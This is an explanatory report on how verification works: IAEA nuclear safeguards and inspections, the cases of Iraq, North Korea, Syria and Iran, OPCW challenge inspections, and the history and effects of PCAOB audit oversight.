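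Frequent balances work much less well against someone who diverts material slowly. Taking 8 kilograms evenly over 52 weeks removes only 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. The agency looks for such losses by adding up the gaps over successive periods. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the total error for the year falls from 80 to about 11 kilograms, which is still more than one significant quantity. The total stays at 80 kilograms if the errors come from an instrument that always reads slightly high, because they don't cancel. Accounting at a very large plant therefore needs support from other measures that can show material moving where it shouldn't.

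### Choosing what to measure

A diverter can also empty some cans and leave the records unchanged. The books then balance perfectly, and inspectors will discover the loss only if they measure one of the cans concerned. They choose at random, using the rule

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

where n is the number of items to check, N the number in the store, d the number that a diverter would have to falsify, and β the accepted chance of missing all of them.

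If a store holds 1,000 cans with two kilograms of plutonium each, a diverter who wants 8 kilograms must empty four. With β = 0.1, the fourth root of β is 0.562, so

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.562) ≈ 438.

Each emptied can has a 0.562 chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all four are left out is about 0.562⁴, or 0.1.

The agency commonly plans for a detection probability of 90, 50 or 20 per cent, which in this store requires 438, 160 or 55 checks respectively. Even the 20 per cent level matches the break-even point in the first deterrence example.

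Sampling saves less work when the material is highly concentrated. If the store held 10,000 cans of such material, the diverter would still need to take only four, and inspectors would have to check about 4,380 for the same 90 per cent chance of detection.

A diverter might instead take half the plutonium from each of eight cans, or a twentieth from each of 80. Inspectors then need to check only 251 cans in the first case and 29 in the second, but their instruments must detect a much smaller shortfall in each can. They therefore use quick tests on many items and precise measurements on a few. The rule assumes that tests never miss a falsified can, so if they do miss some, the true chance of detection is lower.

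The state could also refill its empty cans with material borrowed from another plant while the inspectors are there. To prevent this, the agency inspects several plants at once, or arrives at short notice on random dates. Fuel factories under the short-notice system send their operating figures to a secure electronic mailbox regularly, in some cases daily, so the operator has already committed to those figures when inspectors arrive.

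### Seals and cameras

After inspectors have measured the material in a container, they can seal it so they do not have to measure it again. They thread a metal wire or fibre-optic cable through the container's closure and join the ends with a device that shows signs of tampering. Simple seals have unique markings and can be used only once. Electronic seals log every opening and closing, and some send their data to the agency remotely. Inspectors also examine the cable and the container, since someone could cut through the container wall without touching the seal.

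Seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, the assurance that an item is still the one inspectors verified and that nobody has altered it. If intact, reliable seals cover 900 of the 1,000 cans, inspectors need to sample only the other 100. For the same 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of four emptied cans among those 100, they would check the seals and 44 cans, instead of 438 cans.

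Other devices monitor the plant itself. Radiation detectors at a doorway register used fuel passing through, and instruments on a research reactor's cooling system show whether the reactor has run at high enough power to make undeclared plutonium. Where material is difficult to measure again, as with used fuel in storage, the agency normally uses two surveillance or sealing measures in case one fails. It encrypts and authenticates the data so that a state cannot substitute a false recording.

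A broken seal does not prove diversion, because a worker may have damaged it by accident or opened it in an emergency. Inspectors settle the question by measuring the material again, which requires access. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the material at Iran's bombed plants. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters in June 2026 that inspectors would begin any return by checking whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If the seals were broken, inspectors would have to re-establish the inventory from Iran's own reports and new measurements.

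The agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Why nuclear material can be counted

These methods depend on the physical properties of plutonium and enriched uranium. A kilogram of either can be in only one place at a time and, unlike a computer file, cannot be copied. Both emit radiation that identifies the isotopes present, so inspectors can often test material inside a closed container.

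Bomb material is scarce because making it requires either enrichment plants or reactors and reprocessing plants. Natural uranium is far more common, and a state needs ten tonnes of it for one significant quantity. Full accounting therefore starts only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so it does not cover mines.

The agency can then concentrate its inspectors at a few sensitive plants. The model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, limits routine inspection of a reactor to 50 person-days a year. For plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is generally 30 times the square root of the inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger. The units used equal kilograms for plutonium. The 8,000-kilogram plant could therefore receive up to about 2,680 person-days a year, or nearly nine full-time inspectors if each works 300 days a year, as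 the agreement assumes.

### Resources and yearly conclusions

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 sites, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the agency's annual statement. The agency had 190 states under safeguards and reached a conclusion for 179.

The number of sites has grown faster than the effort in the field. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent just over 14,000 days on verification at more than 1,300 sites in 2023. In 2021, when there were around 280 inspectors, they spent more than 14,600 days. These totals include some travel and rest. The IAEA had already warned in a brochure that safeguards funding was not keeping pace with demand, and Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, again mentioned limited resources when presenting the 2025 results.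 Member states make voluntary contributions, such as money, new equipment and training courses, so some inspected countries help equip the inspectors.

The conclusions the agency can draw about a state depend partly on its legal powers there. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows INFCIRC/153. Many also have an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model, which gives inspectors more information and broader access.

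| States in 2025 | Number | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without the Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
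| States with little or no nuclear activity, on an outdated simplified agreement | 11 | None |
| The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The IAEA dealt with Iran separately. In India and Pakistan, it covers only specified plants and materials, which it found were still in peaceful use. The 11 states without a conclusion have kept an older arrangement that restricts verification on their territory. The IAEA's Board authorised a replacement in 2005, and the agency now declines to draw conclusions for states that have not adopted it. Four more states adopted the replacement in 2025.

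A favourable conclusion means that the agency found no sign of diversion, but sampling and measurement have limits, so it does not claim absolute assurance. The statement about "all nuclear material" also requires evidence that a state has no undeclared material or activities, which counting declared material cannot provide. The IAEA made that statement for 75 states in 2024 as well, and the EU told the Board in June 2026 that the evaluation of the 63 was still under way. For those 63 states and the 32 without the Protocol, the agency's conclusion covers only the material they have declared.

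## Undeclared activity and refused access

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, IAEA inspectors counted the highly enriched uranium fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found none missing. Iraq had accepted safeguards on its entire nuclear stock in 1972, and the agency had never reported a violation by Iraq. The following summer, after the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had spent about a decade on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

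### Why the accounts balanced

Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter U-235 curves more sharply than the rest. The United States had used the technique for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as inefficient, so few people expected another country to use it. Iraq fed its separation machines undeclared uranium, some of it extracted in Iraq from phosphate ore. It was also working on centrifuges and on the design of a bomb.

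A hidden tonne of uranium appears in neither a plant's books nor the inspectors' count, so the declared accounts still balance. Better scales and more frequent counts at Tuwaitha would not have revealed hidden material.

The agency's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material, declared or not, and allowed for special inspections. But routine inspections covered only the agreed strategic points, and the agency had no information of its own about the rest of the country. To demand more access, it would have had to accuse a member in good standing without evidence.

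In April 1991 the Security Council made full access a condition of the ceasefire, but Iraq still tried to hide the equipment. In June its soldiers fired warning shots over inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with separation magnets, and in September troops held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand over documents on weapons work.

Accounting had also nearly failed to detect diversion of the fuel it covered. In 1995, after a senior official defected, Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had planned to seize the fuel that inspectors were counting and turn it into a single bomb. Inspectors came only about twice a year, so Iraq might have got a long way before they noticed if the Gulf War had not interrupted the work.

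### Looking for what a state has left out

In 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that special inspections could extend to places a state had not declared, and the agency began to use intelligence from member governments. North Korea soon tested both. It had declared separating a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and measured how much americium had built up in the plutonium residues. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions.

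American satellite photographs showed what looked like two disguised waste stores. Further samples from there might have settled the matter. The agency showed the photographs to the Board in February 1993 and asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Environmental sampling works because even clean-looking nuclear plants leak slightly. An inspector wipes a wall or bench with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for uranium or plutonium particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures their isotopes. The result can show that somebody enriched uranium nearby, but not how much. Particles can also be carried in from elsewhere. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said the traces came from second-hand centrifuge parts, and the agency later found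 that the evidence mostly supported this.

Inspectors use intelligence to decide where to take samples. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and samples that inspectors took there the next year contained processed uranium. Iran's failure to explain such traces led the Board to find against it in June 2025. But governments that supply tips have their own aims and may be mistaken or selective, so the agency needs its own physical evidence before it relies on a tip.

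The Board approved a model for wider legal powers, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also mines, every building on a nuclear site, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and the making and export of specialised equipment |
| Access within a nuclear site | Strategic points, in routine inspections | Any building, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site |
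| Access elsewhere | Special inspections, almost never used | Other places the state has reported, and any location the agency names for environmental samples |

Under the Protocol, Iraq would have had to report that it was building electromagnetic separators. It would surely have lied, but suppliers' export reports might have exposed the lie. Inspectors at Tuwaitha could also have asked to see a neighbouring building the same day.

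The Protocol still does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. A state that cannot admit them to a location away from its nuclear sites may offer access to a nearby place or another way to answer their question. Joining the Protocol is also voluntary, and in 2025 more than 40 states with comprehensive agreements, including those on outdated simplified terms, had not brought it into force. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt declined it for decades. Brazil objected to new duties for countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and Egypt pointed to Israel, which has never joined the treaty. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003, applied it for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the Board, urged Damascus to adopt it too.

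### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned a whole class of weapons since 1997, and its inspectorate, the OPCW, also works mainly from declarations. Its inspectors monitored declared weapons until their owners had destroyed them. In civilian industry, they check that plants are doing what their owners reported. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections from April 1997 to June 2014, covering over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites.

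Counting chemicals as the IAEA counts plutonium would be impractical, because factories handle them in bulk and many have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both inks and mustard gas. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019), a former OPCW official, describes the industrial inspections as closer to risk assessment and spot checks. Trapp also notes that the ban is wider than the lists of chemicals that guide routine inspection. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody makes it for that purpose, including chemicals not yet invented.

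Routine visits can miss a hidden plant or an unlisted poison, so negotiators added the challenge inspection, using methods that governments had tried out before the treaty was signed. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

The accusing state sends its inspection request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The request must describe the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if the Council is divided or does not act. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state can vote or have a national on the inspection team.

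The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the timetable that follows for an undeclared site.

| Latest time after inspectors reach the country | What the accused state must do |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | Nothing yet, but by now it has learned which site they want |
| 12 hours | Start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | Accept the boundary requested or propose another |
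| 36 hours | Bring the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours | Let them in |

With the minimum notice, a state can keep inspectors out for five days after learning where they want to go, and it need not record departing vehicles on the first day. During the rest of the wait, the team watches the exits and may take air, soil and waste-water samples just outside the site boundary. It can check departing lorries, but not people or their private cars. Five days may be enough to remove munitions, but removing every trace of a nerve agent is much harder because its breakdown products can survive in soil and concrete for years.

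Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what they will see, under rules known as managed access. The state may clear papers from desks, shroud equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed warfare chemicals, their ingredients or their breakdown products are present. A test at a drug company would then show that a sample contains no sarin without revealing the recipe for a new drug.

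The state can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If they may enter five out of 20 and only one hides a weapons laboratory, they have a 25 per cent chance of picking it. If two buildings hide laboratories, the chance of picking at least one is about 45 per cent. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way, for instance by lifting part of a shroud. The treaty forbids it to use managed access to hide a violation, but inspectors may not be able to tell whether a state is hiding a violation or protecting legitimate work.

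### Why nobody has asked for one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection there. At its members' request, the OPCW still keeps staff ready to conduct one, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) describes their preparations.

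Governments seldom explain why they don't request inspections, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A request obliges the accuser to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused may work out where it came from. If inspectors arrive after the evidence has gone, their report will appear to clear a guilty state. The accused can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own sites. Each year without a request probably makes the first one look more hostile.

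Members also had gentler options. Trapp describes how the OPCW treated missing declarations and laws as problems to fix with advice and deadlines, and avoided the word "non-compliance" to prevent bad feeling. This approach was better suited to governments that lacked lawyers or chemists than to a government that was lying.

The Additional Protocol avoids part of this difficulty because the IAEA itself decides which building to visit and can do so routinely. Under the chemical treaty, a government has to make a public accusation to get a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that a government should have requested one, instead of launching airstrikes, after the April 2018 attack on Douma, in which a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people. But OPCW investigators were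 already on their way to Douma, so a challenge inspection would have been more useful for finding the stocks that Syria was suspected of hiding elsewhere.

### Syria's two hidden programmes

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American strikes, after rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations, and by 2014 the OPCW had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW staff compared the declaration with samples and interviews, kept finding gaps, and told the Security Council year after year that it was incomplete. Syria kept them out for long periods. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist* reports that officials described the first round of talks in more than two and a half years and repeated that the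 declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete".

The OPCW also established that sarin and chlorine had been used in the war. In 2018 its members authorised it to name those responsible, over Russian objections, and its investigators went on to attribute several attacks to the Syrian air force. They used fragments, samples and witnesses, and did not need the government's help. Trapp found that the dispute over naming culprits split the organisation's governing bodies. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a state in this way, but Syria still did not open the suspected stores.

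The inspectors got in only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. The OPCW had information about more than 100 additional sites and visited 23 of them in the first year, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 it found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. Russia's delegate complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, but the find confirms what OPCW inspectors had been saying since 2014.

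Syria regained its voting rights at the OPCW in July, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In November the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first in Syria since 2014.

Syria's nuclear case followed a similar course, except that the inspectors had missed the programme altogether. In 2007 Israel bombed an undeclared reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help at Deir el-Zour, in the eastern desert. Syria levelled the ruins, but IAEA inspectors who visited once in 2008 found particles of processed uranium in the soil. After three years of unanswered questions, the Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

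The new government let the inspectors return. In August 2026 they watched workers unearth 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at another undeclared site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past* (2026). That is about seven significant quantities, and 55 tonnes of it was fuel rods. The Board closed the case in September, 19 years after the bombing.

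### From the inspectors to the Security Council

When IAEA inspectors find a problem they cannot resolve, the director general takes it to the Board, which can report the state to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the model safeguards agreement, the Board can make a report without proof of diversion if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a state that refuses access can still be reported.

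The Council is free to ignore the report. Action there takes nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

| Year | State | What the Board reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iraq | Secret enrichment | The Council, already enforcing a ceasefire, demanded full disclosure |
| 1993 | North Korea | Refusal of a special inspection | The Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions, and it tested a bomb in 2006 |
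| 2006 | Iran | Years of concealed nuclear work | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| 2011 | Syria | Undeclared reactor | No action by the Council |
| 2026 | Iran | Unexplained uranium at undeclared sites | A Council meeting in October, which Russia and China opposed |

The Board can also delay. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the latest referral said that, besides its formal postponements, the Board could have reported Iran in November 2025 and June 2026 but did not. Both times, its members hoped that Iran would cooperate, but it did not.

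### Iran after the bombing

On 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran non-compliant, Israel began bombing the country. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation, which Iran justified by citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

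Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reported that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the war and agreed to let inspectors visit. They were about to go when the bombing prevented the visit, and Iran has refused every request since.

The agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month after Britain, France and Germany moved to restore them, though Russia and China disputed that the sanctions were valid. Massoud (2025), in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*, reported in October that inspectors were working at some sites but not at the three bombed enrichment centres. The IAEA (2025) said that by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities.

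This partial return did not last. The United States and Israel began a new war on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision in exchange for sanctions relief. WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* reports that Iran's foreign ministry denied that any inspections were planned at the bombed sites, and that Grossi said the next day that inspections were "going to happen". The deal soon broke down, with the United States accusing Iran of violating its terms on the Strait of Hormuz and resuming its attacks, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026).

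Inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station, which they visited in September and October 2026. They have not seen the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent since before the first attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated in March that somewhat more than 200 kilograms of it remained at Isfahan, with more at Natanz. Satellite images show no repairs at the bombed plants, but they cannot show what is inside underground containers. An IAEA report of 13 November said that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

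The dispute has also moved away from the practical problems that the Cairo agreement addressed, such as contamination and unsafe buildings. Grossi told reporters in Vienna in November that Iran now wants a wider political settlement before inspectors return. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said inspectors would get no access until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended permanently.

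### Who failed?

Critics of verification bodies can conclude from these cases that inspection seems to work best in countries that would have complied anyway. The IAEA gave no warning of Iraq's programme or Syria's reactor, the OPCW could not find Syria's hidden rockets for 12 years, and nobody outside Iran can now say where its most dangerous uranium is.

Defenders reply that inspectors are there to report problems, and that governments must decide how to respond. The sponsors of the September resolution on Iran made this argument, telling the Board that the agency's staff had done their job and that it was time for the Board to do the same. The outcome at the Security Council supports the defenders' view. Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran in October, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, but they can block anything stronger. Ali Vaez of the International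 Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility" for that reason.

Inspectors reported accurately that something was wrong in North Korea in 1993, in Syria over its chemical weapons and in Iran today, but governments could not agree on a response that changed the state's behaviour. Inspectors could do far more when governments backed them, as in Iraq after 1991, where they uncovered and dismantled the nuclear programme. Deterrence depends on both the chance of detection and the penalty, and inspectors can raise only the chance of detection.

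Nuclear inspections gave no warning of Iraq's undeclared program before 1991 or of Syria's undeclared reactor. The Additional Protocol, which allows extra scrutiny, was meant to fix this, but Syria did not have it in 2007 and Iran had stopped applying it by 2021. The states that most need watching can refuse the extra scrutiny, although other governments can learn something from a refusal.

A state may also refuse access for reasons other than hiding a weapons programme. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s, when it had no active weapons programme left to hide, and Iran has reasons for secrecy besides a possible bomb, since its enemies have attacked the places that inspectors want to enter. Grossi has denied that the agency's reports helped to bring on the attacks, and the fact that the first Israeli strikes came one day after the Board's finding does not prove that they did. But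 the accusation affects access whether or not it is true. In November Gharibabadi said that the agency's request to see the damaged plants was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

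## Audit oversight: how it was created and what it changed

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and can hire another firm if they dislike the result. Investors rely on the auditor's signed opinion but cannot see how much work went into it. They rarely find out afterwards either, because most accounts would have been about right even if the auditor had barely checked them.

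### When firms reviewed one another

Until 2002, American audit firms policed themselves. After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, Congress held hearings, and a June 1978 bill proposed outside regulation of audit firms. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) describes the proposal as closely resembling today's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and reports that the profession adopted self-regulation in response. The profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, required every member firm with listed clients to undergo a peer review every three years.

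The reviewers usually came from another audit firm. They read manuals and checklists, interviewed staff and went through the papers from some audits. They then published any systematic weaknesses along with an overall opinion, which could be unmodified (a pass), modified or adverse. Few firms failed to pass. Of the 144 peer review reports in Lennox and Pittman's data that listed exactly three weaknesses, 130 were still passes.

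Each audit firm chose its own reviewer, so reviewers had much the same reason to be lenient as auditors did with their clients. Lennox and Pittman found that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after receiving a modified or adverse opinion. A Public Oversight Board supervised the system, but the trade association paid for it and withdrew the money during a dispute over the board's authority.

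Outsiders could still learn something about audit firms from peer review. Earlier studies that Lennox and Pittman cite found that audit firms with clean opinions gained clients the following year, while those with unfavourable opinions lost them. In records from an insurer of audit firms, unfavourable opinions were also associated with overworked staff and risky clients.

### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

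Enron, a Houston energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest audit firms in the world. That same month, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean peer review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron.

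In April 2002 the House of Representatives passed a reform bill that left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to design much of a new oversight body. A stricter bill from Senator Paul Sarbanes cleared the Senate banking committee on 18 June. A week later WorldCom, a telecoms company and another Andersen client, disclosed that it had wrongly treated about $3.8 billion of running costs as investment. The full Senate passed the Sarbanes bill by 97 to 0 in July, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

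Congress could move that fast partly because many of the ideas already existed. The idea of an outside regulator dated back at least to the 1978 bill. In 2000 the SEC had proposed to stop auditors selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, then settled for a weaker rule after the large firms objected. The 2002 Act banned most of those services. The Senate committee had approved its version of the oversight board before WorldCom's disclosure, so that scandal probably affected the size and speed of the vote more than the board's design. Still, Congress enacted none of these ideas until there was a scandal, and it created the outside regulator 24 years after the 1978 bill.

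The Act replaced peer review of listed companies' audits with inspections by the PCAOB. The board is legally a private organisation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Audit firms no longer choose who inspects them, and inspectors cannot be current employees of an audit firm. Some critics thought the change gave up too much expertise, since peer reviewers had been practising partners and senior managers. The PCAOB answered in 2004 that its inspectors averaged 12 years in practice.

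### How an inspection works

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

The firm knows in advance when inspectors will come, but not which audits they will review. Inspectors mostly choose what to examine based on risk, favouring companies whose accounts are more likely to contain a serious error and concentrating on the complex parts of each audit. They read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the work. If something seems to be missing, the firm can explain why and produce more documents.

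Inspectors judge an audit by the evidence the firm had on the day it signed the audit report. An auditor who accepted a company's inventory figure without testing it would fail, even if the figure later proved correct. The PCAOB (2026) found such failures in three of 64 Deloitte audits, but warns in its report that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. In an early study of 316 inspection reports on small audit firms, cited by Lennox and Pittman, 22 reports disclosed that a client had restated its accounts because of the inspection.

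The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it with the board. After the board approves a final version, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The published report lists the serious deficiencies but does not name the clients.

The board at first withholds inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality control, meaning the way it trains, assigns and supervises its staff, and may publish them only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also hides the faults most likely to affect every client. In March 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released withheld parts of an earlier report because the firm had missed the deadline.

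The board can impose fines and bans, and it can cancel a firm's registration. In April 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, a record at the time, and banned the firm's former head of assurance for life (PCAOB, *All International Updates*). In November 2026 it stripped 97 firms of their registration, the most it has ever removed at once (O'Bannon 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). Penalties are much rarer than findings. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 per cent fewer than the year before.

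Listed companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value. The board's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Companies contribute $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million. Some American proposals for an AI regulator would also have industry fund it. The audit profession cut off the Public Oversight Board's funding, but it can't do that to this board. The SEC can still reduce the board's funding.

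### Falling deficiency rates and a weaker board

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. Jha gives the latest figures.

| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
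| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors pick the risky audits, so these failure rates don't represent audits in general. The rates also vary a lot from year to year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reports that the Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in 2022. It then fell by about two-thirds over the next three years. The quality of the firms' work is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so some of the movement probably comes from how inspectors choose and judge audits.

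CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate at about 1 in 14,000. If the rate had kept improving at its earlier pace, it would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The article also notes that the four reports were dated between 21 May and 22 July 2026, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. It suggests that one or more firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to drop findings, but concedes that this is speculation because the law keeps such challenges confidential.

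Special treatment for the Big Four would not explain why American firms outside the global networks also improved so much. Either more leniency toward all firms or better auditing would fit the whole pattern better. Demetrios Logothetis, the board's chairman since February 2026, says its staff are still working out what produced the results.

The suspicion arises because the board has lost much of its independence. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, that the SEC must be able to remove board members at will. The board survived, but each new SEC leadership could now replace its members. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, made the board cut staff, and reduced its 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent and its chairman's pay by 52 per cent.

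The new board has also started to change the rules. Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' own internal assessments to find risky clients, which could allow them to inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Using these assessments would also give firms some influence over where inspectors look. In June the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board announced plans in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

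### Did inspections make accounts more believable?

Deficiency rates depend on the inspectors' own judgment, so economists have looked for effects elsewhere. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the stock market. If investors trust a company's figures more, its share price should react more strongly when profits turn out higher or lower than expected. For each group of companies they estimated

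share return around the announcement = a + b × (actual earnings − forecast earnings),

where the return covers three days and the forecast is the median of analysts' predictions. The coefficient b measures how strongly investors respond to a given surprise.

The PCAOB began limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and full inspections of all large firms in 2004. Gipper and colleagues measured how strongly share prices responded to earnings surprises. They compared the change among the inspected firms' clients with the change among foreign companies that were also listed in the United States but whose auditors were not covered by the first inspections. Relative to that comparison group, the response rose by almost 20 per cent, so a surprise that had previously moved a share price by 1 per cent would now move it by nearly 1.2 per cent.

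Other things changed in those years, including companies' own behaviour after Enron and the Act's new rules on internal controls. But the increase in b was not concentrated among former Andersen clients, who had the strongest reason to show that their accounts were reliable, and it was larger among companies exempt from the main internal-control rule. The study also compared small audit firms with one another, without using foreign companies. The PCAOB first inspected these firms at different points over three years, and b again rose after inspection.

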